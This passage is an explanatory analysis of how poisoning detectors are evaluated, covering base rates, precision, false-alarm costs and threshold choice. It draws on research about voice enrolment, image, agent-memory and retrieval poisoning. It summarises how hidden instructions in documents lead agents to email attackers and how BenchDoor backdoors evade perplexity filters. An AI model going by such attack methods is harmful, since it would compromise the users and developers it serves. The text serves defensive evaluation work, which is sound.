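| Guardian, noisy VoxCeleb data | 0.863 (by formula) | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Guardian, trained without rebalancing | 0.960 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
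| Guardian, cloned voices | 0.953 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| DeepSonar, real voices | 0.891 | 0.49 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Flag nobody | 0.950 | 0.50 | 0 | undefined |

All three rank Guardian's main result first and reveal the weakness of the baseline that flags nobody. MCC is undefined for that baseline because its formula would divide by zero. Some software reports zero instead, which can affect comparisons between papers.

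Balanced accuracy gives recall half the weight, and it stays the same if the poisoned share changes. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it for testing language models that judge the answers of other models, partly because F1 doesn't count the cases that a detector correctly left unflagged. However, balanced accuracy can be high even when a detector raises many false alarms. Guardian scores 0.85 on VoxCeleb, but it would wrongly flag 128 of 950 honest customers while catching 42 attacks. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) similarly warns that, in software that looks for early cancer in the oesophagus, a modest false positive rate can still produce an unmanageable number of false alarms when the disease is rare.

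F1 does reflect those false alarms, because it compares their number with the number of poisoned accounts caught. This is why Guardian's F1 is only 0.63, although Guardian catches 95% of poisoned accounts. But F1 changes with the share of accounts that are poisoned. If 10% of accounts were poisoned and Guardian's recall and false positive rate stayed the same, its F1 would be 0.77. F1 scores are therefore not directly comparable between papers that test with different poisoned shares.

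F1 also depends on which class researchers treat as positive. Baygin and colleagues give a set of results where F1 is 0.727 with one class as positive and 0.984 with the other. Guardian's F1 is 0.63 for finding poisoned accounts and 0.97 for finding normal ones. A paper that reports only the average of the two scores can make a weak detector look strong. MCC is the same whichever class is treated as positive.

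No single score can replace recall and the false positive rate, because different pairs of these rates can produce the same score. In the table, Guardian on VoxCeleb and Guardian without rebalancing have almost identical F1 and MCC, but they make different kinds of mistakes. On VoxCeleb, Guardian catches 83% of poisoned accounts but wrongly flags 13.5% of normal ones, which would overwhelm reviewers. The version without rebalancing misses 73% of poisoned accounts and wrongly flags 0.6% of normal ones.

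*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) also criticises MCC because it depends on how often a system makes each decision, even though that frequency is neither good nor bad in itself. In the formula above, for the same difference between recall and false positive rate, MCC is higher the further γ is from one half, so when poisoned accounts are rare, it is higher for a detector that flags few accounts.

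This matters most if a developer uses the score to choose between detectors or set a threshold. In a simulation with two overlapping groups, Holzmann and Klar found the threshold with the highest MCC for different shares of the rare group. Recall at that threshold was 0.77 when the rare group made up 30% of cases, 0.51 at 5% and 0.32 at 1%. Versions of F1 that put more weight on recall or on precision followed the same pattern. Accuracy is even worse because it favours a stricter threshold. At 5%, the threshold with the highest accuracy requires the evidence to be 19 times as likely under poisoning as without it, compared with about 7 times for MCC.

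*An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) simulated events with frequencies from one in a hundred to one in a million. In one setting, the threshold that maximised F1 rose from about 0.55 to 0.99 as events became rarer. The paper concludes that MCC, though often recommended for unequal classes, is not reliable for extremely rare events either.

### How fair was the comparison with other detectors?

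Li and colleagues compared Guardian with three other methods. A support vector machine, or SVM, looks for a boundary between two classes. K-nearest neighbours, or KNN, classifies a case by the most similar known ones. The third was a network with 14 fully connected layers, in which every artificial neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. It stands for the earlier defence of face login by Cole and colleagues. These are the results in the first version of the study:

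| Detector | Accuracy, 5% poisoned | Recall, 5% | Accuracy, 10% poisoned | Recall, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.543 | 0.754 | 0.488 | 0.452 |
| KNN | 0.520 | 0.583 | 0.520 | 0.528 |
| Fully connected network | 0.639 | 0.804 | 0.529 | 0.588 |
| Guardian | 0.950 | 0.953 | 0.939 | 0.910 |

The abstract summarises this as about 95% accuracy for Guardian and 60% for existing approaches. Accuracy is a poor measure here because flagging nobody would also beat every existing approach by more than 30 points. The recall figures are better evidence. With 5% of accounts poisoned, the fully connected network caught 80% of them, which is closer to Guardian's recall than the accuracy figures suggest. However, the formula implies that it also wrongly flagged 37% of normal accounts.

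The comparison was also uneven, because Li and colleagues didn't give the other methods Guardian's rebalanced training, pairs of recordings or combination of ten predictions. The lack of pairs may have hurt them most, since Guardian itself did about as badly when it received single embeddings. The experiment therefore shows that the complete Guardian system works much better than standard methods applied to single recordings, but not that its type of network is better than an SVM or a fully connected network that can compare recordings.

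The formula also implies that the rival SVM and KNN methods wrongly flagged 47% and 48% of normal accounts. This is odd, because a method trained on data with 5% poisoned accounts would normally flag very few, as Guardian did without rebalancing. The error rates are closer to what we would expect if the two methods were trained on equal numbers of poisoned and normal accounts and learned little. If that is what happened, a shortage of poisoned examples didn't cause their poor results.

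Arp and colleagues recommend that researchers always include simple methods in such comparisons. An obvious one would be to measure the cosine similarity between all pairs of recordings in an account and flag the account if some pairs are unusually dissimilar. This might fail because Deep Speaker learns to bring recordings with the same label together, but its failure would be a good argument for using a neural network.

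Li and colleagues tried every number of neighbours from 1 to 30 and chose 11 because it had the lowest expected error rate, but they do not make clear which accounts they used for this. Arp and colleagues list tuning on test data as a common mistake in security research, because it makes results look better than they would be on new cases. Minimising the error rate is also a problem because it is the same as maximising accuracy, which can lead to choosing a setting that misses more poisoned accounts when there are few of them.

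Li and colleagues also report each result as a single point, with no confidence intervals and no curve of recall against false positives. The gap between a recall of 0.266 and one of 0.952 is far too large to be chance, but small differences, such as those between attackers of the same and of a different gender, may be. A rival detector that performs worse at its one reported threshold might compare differently at another.

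## How many honest users are flagged for each poisoned account caught?

The number of false alarms per poisoned account caught depends on how rare poisoned accounts are and on the detector's recall and false positive rate. Guardian, the detector from the voice study, had a recall of 0.952 and a false positive rate of 0.057 on LibriSpeech. At those rates, it wrongly flags about one honest user for each poisoned account it catches if 5% of accounts are poisoned, and about 60 if 0.1% are. Here, "honest users" means the owners of normal accounts, although the victim of an enrolment attack is honest too.

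### The precision formula

The detector correctly flags a fraction π × recall of all accounts and wrongly flags a fraction (1 − π) × false positive rate. Therefore:

- Precision = correct flags / all flags = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)
- Honest users flagged per poisoned account caught = (1 − π)/π × false positive rate/recall

For Guardian, the false positive rate divided by recall is 0.06. The other factor, (1 − π)/π, is the number of normal accounts for each poisoned one, which is 19 when 5% of accounts are poisoned and 999 when 0.1% are. The table shows the results for a service with a million accounts.

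| Poisoned share | Poisoned accounts caught | Honest users flagged | Honest users flagged per catch | Precision | False positive rate needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95,200 | 51,300 | 0.5 | 65% | 10.6% |
| 5% | 47,600 | 54,150 | 1.1 | 47% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 9,520 | 56,430 | 5.9 | 14% | 0.96% |
| 0.1% | 952 | 56,943 | 60 | 1.6% | 0.095% |

As poisoned accounts become rarer, the number of catches falls a hundredfold while the number of honest users flagged barely changes.

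The last column is the false positive rate at which precision is 50%, calculated as recall × π/(1 − π). At a poisoned share of 0.1%, Guardian's false positive rate would have to be 60 times lower to reach 50% precision. Perfect recall would raise its precision only from 1.6% to 1.7%. At a share of 5%, Guardian's precision is just under 50%, which is why it was slightly less accurate than flagging nobody.

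At the rates measured on the noisier VoxCeleb recordings, Guardian would flag 162 honest users per catch if 0.1% of accounts were poisoned.

The experimenters set the poisoned share at 5%, but an operator usually doesn't know the real share and can learn little about it from the number of flags. Guardian would flag 5.7% of a million accounts if none were poisoned and 5.8% if 1,000 were. An operator who knows the false positive rate only to the nearest half a percentage point could not tell the two cases apart.

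A detector with low precision can still be useful. When 0.1% of accounts are poisoned, Guardian narrows a million accounts to about 58,000 that include 95% of the poisoned ones. An account it does not flag has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being poisoned, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the check. Whether the detector is worth using depends on what happens to the 57,000 honest users it flags.

### Lessons from intrusion detection

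Researchers who search computer logs for break-ins have long faced the same problem. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) introduces it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If the disease affects one person in 10,000, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The base-rate fallacy is to ignore how rare the disease is and assume that the chance is 99%.

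Axelsson then imagines a small office network that logs a million records a day. Two break-ins a day each leave traces in ten records, so only 20 records in a million show evidence of an attack. Even with perfect recall, a false positive rate of one in 100,000 gives a precision of only 66%. A rate of one in 1,000 gives about 2%. Axelsson had no good data on real break-ins, so their number is an assumption. A voice service has an easier task if it checks each account only once, but the same formula applies.

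Beznosov's lecture slides *Intrusion Detection* (2012) quote two conclusions from this argument. The first is that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. The second is that false alarms should be compared with the number of intrusions one expects to detect, not with the largest possible number of false alarms. The "per catch" column in the table above uses the expected number of detections, while the false positive rate uses the largest possible number of false alarms.

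Axelsson's calculation assumes that a security officer can tolerate half of all alarms being false. Research on operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggests that most would have lost trust in the system by that point, though Axelsson knew of no such experiments in computer security. If reviewers start dismissing flags without checking them, the defence as a whole will catch fewer attacks than the detector's recall suggests.

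Arp and colleagues warn against ignoring the base rate when interpreting suitable measures, which they treat as a separate mistake from using unsuitable ones such as accuracy. In their example, a detector has a seemingly excellent 99% recall and 1% false positive rate. If there is one attack for every 100 normal cases, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches. They found this mistake fully present in 10% of the 30 papers they reviewed. When they surveyed the researchers who wrote them, 77% of respondents agreed that it is frequent in security research.

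Arp and colleagues recommend reporting precision and recall for rare attacks, but warn that precision is misleading if the test contains an unrealistically large share of attacks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) mentions a test set in which 40% of cases were attacks. With that share of attacks, Guardian's precision would be 92%.

Erbacher also found that papers use the term "false alarm rate" for different quantities. For Guardian at a poisoned share of 0.1%, four of these definitions give very different results:

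- The fraction of normal accounts that it flags is 5.7%.
- The fraction of flags that are wrong is 98.4%.
- The fraction of poisoned accounts that it misses is 4.8%.
- The average of the first and third figures is 5.3%.

Only the first definition is the false positive rate used in the precision formula. Erbacher rejects the last two as errors because a missed account raises no alarm.

### Measuring false positives on ordinary users

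The formula also assumes that the false positive rate was measured on people like those who use the service. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) shows how much can go wrong when it wasn't. The paper studies AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as email and can store information between sessions. An attacker hides an instruction in a document, and the agent saves the instruction to memory. In a later session the agent retrieves it and sends the attacker an email. The detector's only input is the sequence of tools the agent uses, and its main warning sign is a memory lookup followed by an email.

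In the first version of the paper, the false positive rate came from sessions in which the attacker had poisoned the memory but the attack had failed. Of these 601 sessions, 320 used a defence that removed the agent's tool for retrieving memories. The main warning sign could not appear in those 320 sessions, so they gave little evidence about ordinary use.

Leong then ran 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models. The memory contained only legitimate facts, such as meeting times and project deadlines, and the agent had to email its team. The detector flagged 41.2% of these sessions. The rate was 24.7% when looking up facts was optional and 57.6% when it was mandatory. The detector flagged every session in which the agent consulted a stored fact before sending an email, and none of the others. It had learned to recognise this sequence, which attacks require but careful agents also follow in normal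 work.

The 41.2% is an average over the experiment's conditions, not an estimate for any real service. A service where agents rarely use memory would see fewer false alarms. But even at the lower rate of 24.7%, with a recall of 0.98 and an attack in 1% of sessions, precision is only 3.9%, or about 25 false alarms for every attack caught. Leong withdrew an earlier recommendation to use the detector as a first filter.

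A proposed fix failed for the same reason. Leong considered flagging only emails to addresses outside the organisation. This flagged nothing in the harmless sessions, but only because all their emails went to colleagues. In a new test, agents had legitimate reasons to write to clients, suppliers and auditors. Of the 129 external emails they sent, the combined rule flagged 58, or 45%.

The voice study has a milder version of this problem. Its main false positive rate comes from audiobook recordings, while real customers may enrol on a phone in a noisy room. The 13.5% rate on VoxCeleb may be closer to what they would experience, but only a test on the service's own customers could confirm this.

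### Tests without any poisoned data

A detector also needs a test on clean data, because a service may go for long periods without an attack. Every flag in such a test is a false positive. Guardian classifies each new account separately, so its false positive rate should be about the same whether or not other accounts are poisoned. Some other defences compare all the data to determine how much to remove, and they may behave differently when no accounts are poisoned.

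*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the voice study, tests a filter for collections of images with captions. The filter checks for signs of poisoning, such as an unusually common phrase or a caption that differs from those of similar images. It ranks the examples by several such signs and removes those near the top of more than one ranking. The poisoned share of the collection is unknown, so the filter decides how many examples to remove by looking for a clear break between suspicious and ordinary ones.

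Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed on average 98.4% of poisoned examples and 5.4% of clean ones. In another test, which mixed four attacks, 600 of 100,000 examples were poisoned. TraceGuard removed 5,000 examples, including 513 (85.5%) of the poisoned ones, so it discarded almost nine clean examples for each poisoned one it caught.

TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the examples from clean collections with a single source, and 20% from a clean mixture of four sources. One reason is that it falls back on the smallest fraction it considers when it finds no clear break, so it always removes something. Removing more data doesn't guarantee that it catches any poison. When Li, Xiao and colleagues varied the amount of poison from an attack called BadCLIP++, the filter removed 10% of the collection at each of four poison levels below 5% and caught none of the poisoned examples.

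*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that can remove nothing. It checks a classifier's training images using 30 trusted images from each class. For each image, it tries to reproduce the network's response as a mixture of the responses to the trusted images. If the responses to many images in a class differ from their reconstructions in the same direction, those images may share a hidden trigger. SCR searches a class for poisoned images only if this shared difference is far stronger than in most other classes.

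On three image collections with up to 12 attacks each, SCR caught more than 99.5% of poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of clean ones. On the same three collections without poison, it flagged no class and removed no images. Without the comparison between classes, SCR's average false positive rate in the attack tests rose to between 47% and 63%.

This is better evidence than a low false positive rate under attack alone, but it covers only three standard research collections. The method also assumes that the attacker targets a single class, which then stands out. An attack on many classes might not make any of them stand out.

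Even SCR's low error rates do not guarantee high precision. In one test, 1% of images were poisoned, recall was 98.2% and the false positive rate was 1.02%. By the formula, about half the flagged images were clean.

### Who gets flagged

An average false positive rate can hide large differences between groups. In TraceGuard's clean mixture of four equally large sources, the filter removed 5.7% of the examples from one source and 41.4% from another. When the filter was run on the worst-affected source alone, it removed only 5%. A group's false positive rate can therefore depend on which other groups are in the data.

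SCR's false positives are all in the classes it selects to search. In one attack on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes, the attacker poisoned 500 of the 5,000 images in one class. SCR wrongly flagged 2.44% of all clean images, or about 1,200. If they all came from the attacked class, they made up about 27% of its clean images. When Yang and colleagues removed the flagged images and retrained the classifiers, accuracy on the targeted class was on average 2.3 to 3.6 points lower than when they removed only the poisoned images.

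In Leong's study, the detector's false-positive rate varied between AI models. It flagged 76% to 100% of harmless sessions for models that habitually consulted memory before acting, and none for several models that did not. The same model could behave differently with another kind of memory search, so an operator cannot assume that a low rate will last after a software change.

This evidence concerns data sources, image classes and AI models, not groups of people. It is not yet known whether voice detectors more often flag people with particular accents, speech disorders or cheap microphones. Cheap microphones are a plausible cause of false flags, because Guardian has a higher false positive rate on noisy recordings. Erbacher argues that researchers should study false positives as closely as the attacks they catch. Comparing flagged and unflagged honest users would be a good start.

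### Repeated checks

A service may check an account more than once, for example whenever a customer updates their voiceprint. If each check wrongly flags a fraction *f* of honest users and the errors are independent, then:

- Fraction of honest users flagged at least once in *n* checks = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Guardian flags 5.7% of honest users in each check, so ten checks flag 44% of them at least once. The later checks add little benefit because the first already catches 95.2% of poisoned accounts. In a service with a million accounts, of which 1,000 are poisoned, a second check would catch about 46 more poisoned accounts and flag about 54,000 more honest users, or more than 1,100 honest users for each additional poisoned account caught.

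Errors are rarely independent in practice. If something permanent about a user's voice or microphone causes the flag, every check may flag the same 5.7% of honest users. Leong's detector is an extreme example, since it flags a harmless agent every time the agent looks up a stored fact before sending an email. Ten checks produce an average of 0.57 wrong flags per honest user whether or not errors are independent, but consistent errors concentrate those flags on a few people instead of spreading them over many.

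Repeating the check can also reduce false alarms if an operator acts only on accounts flagged both times. If the errors were independent, recall would be 90.6% and the false positive rate 0.32%. With 0.1% of accounts poisoned, the service would then flag about 3.6 honest users for each poisoned account caught, instead of 60. Repeating the check requires new recordings, and even then a permanent cause could produce the same error twice.

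### What a flag costs

When Guardian suspends an honest customer's enrolment, the delay may be short if the human experts respond quickly, but 57,000 cases could create a long queue.

Erbacher cites a rate of 12 alerts per hour for a network traffic analyst. If a voice account also took five minutes to review, the roughly 58,000 accounts flagged at a share of 0.1% would take about 4,800 hours, or about five hours for each poisoned account caught. In Erbacher's own example, a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of the data packets entering a large network, and reviewing those packets would take nearly 37,000 analysts per shift. The example treats every packet as a separate case, and Erbacher acknowledges that the problem is smaller when a detector examines whole sessions.

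Automatic exclusion takes no reviewer time, but an honest user who is wrongly excluded gets no chance to correct the mistake. Filters such as TraceGuard work this way when they delete training data. Li, Xiao and colleagues warn that unequal removal can change the make-up of a collection, and that removal does not prove a contributor had bad intent.

In the enrolment attack, exclusion is unfair even when the flag is correct, because the account belongs to the victim. Excluding it keeps the attacker out but also denies the victim the service. Asking every flagged customer for new recordings is better. This takes a wrongly flagged customer a few minutes and gives a victim a clean voiceprint. However, the new recordings must reach the service by a route the attacker does not control. If he still has access to the victim's home router, he can replace half of them again.

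## How should the threshold be set and the trade-off reported?

Most detectors score each account and flag those whose score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold catches more poisoned accounts but wrongly flags more normal ones. Guardian's score, for example, is the number of poisoned accounts among the 11 most similar training accounts. Its threshold is six, but an operator could choose four or nine instead.

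### The two curves

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. It runs from the point where both rates are 0, because the threshold is so high that the detector flags nobody, to the point where both are 1, because the detector flags everybody. Random scores give a straight line between these points. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at the same thresholds.

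The table gives points on both curves for a detector similar to Guardian. Guardian's curves are unpublished, so the figures are based on the assumption that the scores of poisoned and normal accounts follow bell curves of equal width, spaced to match Guardian's reported rates.

| False positive rate | Recall | Precision, 5% poisoned | Precision, 0.1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97.5% | 34% | 1.0% |
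| 5.7% | 95.2% | 47% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 82% | 81% | 7.6% |
| 0.1% | 56% | 97% | 36% |

The ROC curve does not depend on the share of accounts that are poisoned, but the precision-recall curve drops as that share falls. *Resolving power* (2023) explains that, for any given set of test accounts, each point on one curve corresponds to a point on the other. The two curves therefore differ in what they make easy to see.

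### What the area under a curve measures

Researchers often summarise a curve by the area under it. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned account scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector has an area of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

The detector in the table has an ROC area of about 0.99, yet it misses 44% of poisoned accounts at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The area averages recall over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%, and rates below 1% make up a hundredth of that range. A detector could catch no poisoned accounts until it had wrongly flagged 1% of normal accounts, catch all of them after that, and still have an area of 0.99. In a service with a million accounts, such a detector would flag about 10,000 normal accounts before it caught a poisoned one.

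The area under the precision-recall curve is the average precision over all levels of recall. A detector that scores accounts at random gets an area about equal to the share of accounts that are poisoned, so an area of 0.3 is poor if half the accounts are poisoned and very good if 0.1% are. *Plan First, Judge Later, Run Better* (2026) gives the usual argument for preferring this area when positives are rare. Precision does not depend on how many normal accounts the detector correctly left alone, so having many easy normal accounts cannot make a detector look good.

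McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the claim that the precision-recall area is better for rare positives. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that make this claim. Of these, 167 cite no source, and another 135 cite only sources that do not make it.

Their main argument is mathematical. Set the threshold at the score of each poisoned account in turn, and let γ be the fraction of all accounts that score above it. Then:

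- ROC area = 1 − average of the false positive rate
- Precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (false positive rate / γ)

Since γ is small at high thresholds, dividing by it gives more weight to normal accounts with very high scores. Suppose a detector ranks ten accounts and puts the two poisoned ones second and sixth. The ROC area is 0.69, and it rises to 0.75 if either poisoned account moves up one place. The precision-recall area is 0.42, and it rises to 0.67 if the second-place account moves up one place, but only to 0.45 if the sixth-place one does.

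McDermott and colleagues recommend the precision-recall area when false alarms do much more harm than misses, and the ROC area when misses do more harm or the relative harm is unknown. In their view, the rarity of poisoned accounts alone is no reason to prefer either measure. Rarity still matters indirectly, because if the harm from each kind of error stays the same, an operator should use a stricter threshold when poisoned accounts are rarer. The order of the highest-scoring accounts then matters most.

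The precision-recall area has two further drawbacks. First, it can favour groups with a higher share of poisoned accounts. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, with 5% and 1% positives, and repeatedly adjusted a model's ranking to increase either the ROC area or the precision-recall area. Increasing the ROC area improved the ranking in both groups. Increasing the precision-recall area mainly helped the 5% group, and in the more realistic version of the simulation it made the ranking in the 1% group worse. The effect was weaker on four real datasets, and inconsistent where the groups had similar shares of positives. Second, a precision-recall curve is an imprecise estimate when the sample is small and positives are rare, as *Resolving power* warns.

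When one detector's ROC curve is above another's everywhere, both areas rank the two detectors in the same order. The two rankings can differ only if the curves cross, and then an operator needs to know which detector is better at the threshold the service will use.

### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

A more useful figure is recall at a false positive rate that a service could tolerate, such as 1% or 0.1%. To measure recall at 1%, researchers take normal accounts not used for training or the final test and find the score that only 1% of them exceed. That score is the threshold they apply to the test accounts. If they chose the threshold on the test accounts, it would fit chance features of those accounts and the result would look too good. A rate of 0.1% requires many normal accounts, because with only 1,000 the threshold depends on a single account.

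Researchers should also report the false positive rate measured in the test, because it may differ from the target. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) compares ten defences for language-model systems that look up documents before answering a question. The defences try to filter out false documents that attackers have planted in the collection. One filter, DRS, had a threshold meant to block 1% of clean documents, but it blocked 10.3%. Another, based on how improbable the text is, had the same target but blocked only 0.3%.

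Some detectors cannot reach a chosen false-positive rate. Guardian's vote has only 12 possible results, from zero to 11 poisoned neighbours. Even if it flagged only accounts with 11 poisoned neighbours, it might flag more than 0.1% of normal accounts. Kumar and Sahaym recommend reporting how many different scores a detector produces.

They also recommend comparing defences at the same false positive rate. In their test on financial documents, a filter called TrustRAG missed 0.9% of the poisoned documents but blocked 66.5% of the clean ones. Matching the rates is unnecessary only when one defence has both higher recall and a lower false positive rate than the other.

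In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) limited the false positive rate when they tested two standard filters. In their attack, BenchDoor, the attacker offers developers training data that raises a language model's score on a popular test but also plants a backdoor. The first filter flags texts with high perplexity, meaning that another language model, GPT-2, assigns them low probability. With the false positive rate limited to 5%, this filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in a set of multiple-choice questions, and none in a set of tweets or a set of harmless questions on sensitive subjects. Flagging 5% of examples at random would have caught about 5% of the poisoned examples.

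This happened because poisoned texts were usually less surprising than clean ones. The ROC areas were 0.414, 0.098 and 0.084, all below the 0.5 expected from random scores. The second filter flags examples that the model still predicts badly after some training on the poisoned data. Its ROC areas were 0.029 or lower, probably because the poisoned examples all share a simple pattern that a model learns quickly.

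Reversing the scores would turn an area of 0.098 into 0.902, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that filtering in the opposite direction might help. But an operator without known poisoned examples would not know which direction to choose. Here the area shows that the scores contain information but are reversed, whereas a recall of zero at 5% could also mean that they contain no information.

Wu and colleagues tested the filters on equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples. This would make precision look much too high, though it does not bias recall or the false positive rate. If the perplexity filter wrongly flagged 5% of clean multiple-choice questions, its precision would be 36% in the balanced test but about 3% in the training data, where 5% of examples were poisoned.

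### What each error costs

To choose a threshold, an operator has to decide how bad a missed poisoned account is compared with a false alarm. The expected cost combines both:

- Expected cost per account = π × cost of a miss × (1 − recall) + (1 − π) × cost of a false alarm × false positive rate

If both errors cost 1, the formula gives 1 minus accuracy, so choosing the most accurate detector means treating both errors as equally bad.

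Guardian and its version without rebalanced training illustrate the choice. Guardian's recall and false positive rate are 0.952 and 0.057, compared with 0.266 and 0.006 without rebalancing. Its recall is 0.686 higher and its false positive rate is 0.051 higher. Guardian is therefore cheaper if:

- cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > (1 − π)/π × 0.051/0.686

The next table shows which option is best, depending on how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. Flagging nobody is one of the options.

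| Poisoned share | Flag nobody | Guardian without rebalancing | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | below 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.4 | above 1.4 |
| 1% | below 2.2 | 2.2 to 7.4 | above 7.4 |
| 0.1% | below 23 | 23 to 74 | above 74 |

Suppose a miss is as bad as ten false alarms. Guardian is then the best choice when 5% or 1% of accounts are poisoned. At 0.1%, its errors do more than four times as much harm as those of the version without rebalancing, and flagging nobody does less harm than either. If a miss is bad enough, reviewing every account is better than using Guardian. When 5% of accounts are poisoned, this happens once a miss is more than about 370 times as bad as a false alarm.

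These ratios are easier to judge as hours of a reviewer's time. If a review takes five minutes, 74 false alarms take about six hours. A bank could easily lose more than that time costs if a stranger got into a customer's account, so Guardian might be worthwhile even if only 0.1% of accounts are poisoned. But false alarms also inconvenience honest customers, which counts against using Guardian.

The formula also omits the time spent reviewing correctly flagged accounts, which an operator can include by subtracting the cost of one review from the cost of a miss. It assumes that every false alarm costs the same, but in a long queue each extra case delays all the later ones.

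If the detector estimates the probability *p* that an account is poisoned, the costs give a threshold directly. Flagging the account has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of *p* × cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper when:

- *p* > 1 / (1 + cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm)

The threshold is 50% if both errors are equally bad and about 9% if a miss is ten times as bad. These thresholds are right only if the estimated probabilities are correct for the real share of poisoned accounts. For example, a correct estimate of 67% in Guardian's rebalanced training mix corresponds to about 1% in a service where 0.1% of accounts are poisoned. The operator can correct an estimate by dividing its odds by the ratio of poisoned to normal accounts in training and multiplying by the ratio in the service.

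### Cost functions in voice evaluations

Speaker-recognition researchers have used such a formula for decades and call it a detection cost function. Since 1996, NIST has run evaluations in which a system decides whether a particular person, the target speaker, is talking in a recording. A miss occurs when the system fails to recognise the target speaker, and a false alarm occurs when it accepts someone else. The organisers decide in advance the cost of each error and the share of recordings assumed to contain the target speaker.

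NIST (2004) set the cost of a miss at ten times that of a false alarm in its evaluation plan. NIST made the two costs equal in its 2020 challenge and kept them equal in the plan by NIST (2024), which averages the results for two assumed shares. TidyVoice's *Evaluation Plan* for a 2026 challenge uses the same kind of formula.

The ASVspoof challenges test detectors of fake speech. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) assumes that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a real speaker. It calls rejecting a real speaker a "miss" and accepting a fake a "false alarm", the reverse of the usage here. The table below treats the fake as the thing to detect, so accepting a fake is a miss.

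NIST and the ASVspoof organisers make costs easier to read by dividing them by the cost of the better of two trivial systems, one that always accepts and one that always rejects. The result equals the fraction of rare cases missed plus a weight times the false positive rate. TidyVoice gives its formula without this division, so the table shows what its weight would be after dividing.

| Evaluation | Rare case | Assumed share | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Weight of the false positive rate |
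|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2004 | target speaker | 1% | 10 | 1 | 9.9 |
| NIST, 2020 | target speaker | 5% | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| NIST, 2024 | target speaker | 1% and 0.5% | 1 | 1 | 99 and 199 |
| TidyVoice, 2026 | target speaker | 1% | 1 | 1 | 99 |
| ASVspoof 5, 2024 | fake recording | 5% | 10 | 1 | 1.9 |

The choice of weight can change which option has the lowest cost. With the ASVspoof 5 weight, Guardian would have a cost of 0.16 and the version without rebalancing 0.75, compared with 1 for flagging nobody. With a weight of 99, Guardian's cost would rise to 5.7 and the other version's to 1.3, so flagging nobody would be best. These weights were meant for other tasks, so a test of a poisoning defence needs its own weights and reasons for them.

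The assumed share of attacks need not match the share in the test data, and *Optimizing Tandem Speaker Verification and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2022) notes that it usually does not. About 80% of the recordings in the main ASVspoof 5 test are fake, but the cost function uses a share of 5%. Researchers can therefore test on many attacks and still weight the errors as if attacks were rare.

Earlier ASVspoof challenges ranked detectors by their equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the fraction of fake recordings missed equals the fraction of real recordings wrongly rejected. At its reported threshold, Guardian has nearly equal error rates, missing 4.8% of poisoned accounts and wrongly flagging 5.7% of normal ones. But a service has no particular reason to want the two rates to be equal.

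A complete voice login can fail in more than two ways. *t-DCF* (2018) adds the errors of a fake-speech detector to those of the speaker-recognition system behind it, with separate weights for each. *a-DCF* (2024) applies to any system that gives a single score, and separately weights rejecting the right person, accepting an ordinary stranger and accepting a fake. An evaluation of the enrolment attack could add a fourth error, accepting an attacker whose voice is already part of the voiceprint.

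### Good rankings with bad thresholds

The ASVspoof 5 results include two costs for each entry. The minimum cost uses the best threshold for the test data, which the organisers can find only because they know the right answers. The actual cost uses a threshold fixed in advance. The best entry among those allowed to use outside training data had a minimum cost of 0.075 but an actual cost of 1.000, the same cost as accepting every recording.

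Wang and colleagues explain that this system's scores were on the wrong scale. The fixed threshold is meant for scores that are the logarithm of how much more likely a recording is to be real than fake. Many teams instead submitted scores between 0 and 1, which were all above the threshold, so their systems accepted every fake. Of the 34 entries in this part of the challenge, 14 had an actual cost of exactly 1.000. Another entry had almost identical minimum and actual costs, 0.1665 and 0.1669.

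This failure was partly due to the rules, because the organisers encouraged teams to convert their scores but did not require it. However, conversion does not always solve the problem. *WeDefense* (2026) used the ASVspoof 5 development data to convert a fake-speech detector's scores. The detector's actual cost on the evaluation data, which has different speakers and attacks, fell from 0.417 to 0.224, compared with only 0.047 on the development data.

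Kumar and Sahaym found a more serious case with a document filter they had trained themselves. It caught every planted document in a medical collection without blocking any clean ones. The planted documents were much shorter than the clean ones, so the researchers padded them to a normal length with shuffled words from clean documents. The ROC area was still high, at 0.953, but the filter now missed 98.6% of the planted documents at its normal threshold. At a threshold that blocked 5% of clean documents, it would have missed 32.1%.

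RAGuard, a published filter, had the same ROC area of 0.953 in a test on general-knowledge questions. At its own threshold, it missed only 19.1% of the planted documents and blocked 6.5% of the clean ones. The two tests used different collections, but someone who saw only the ROC areas would have expected similar error rates.

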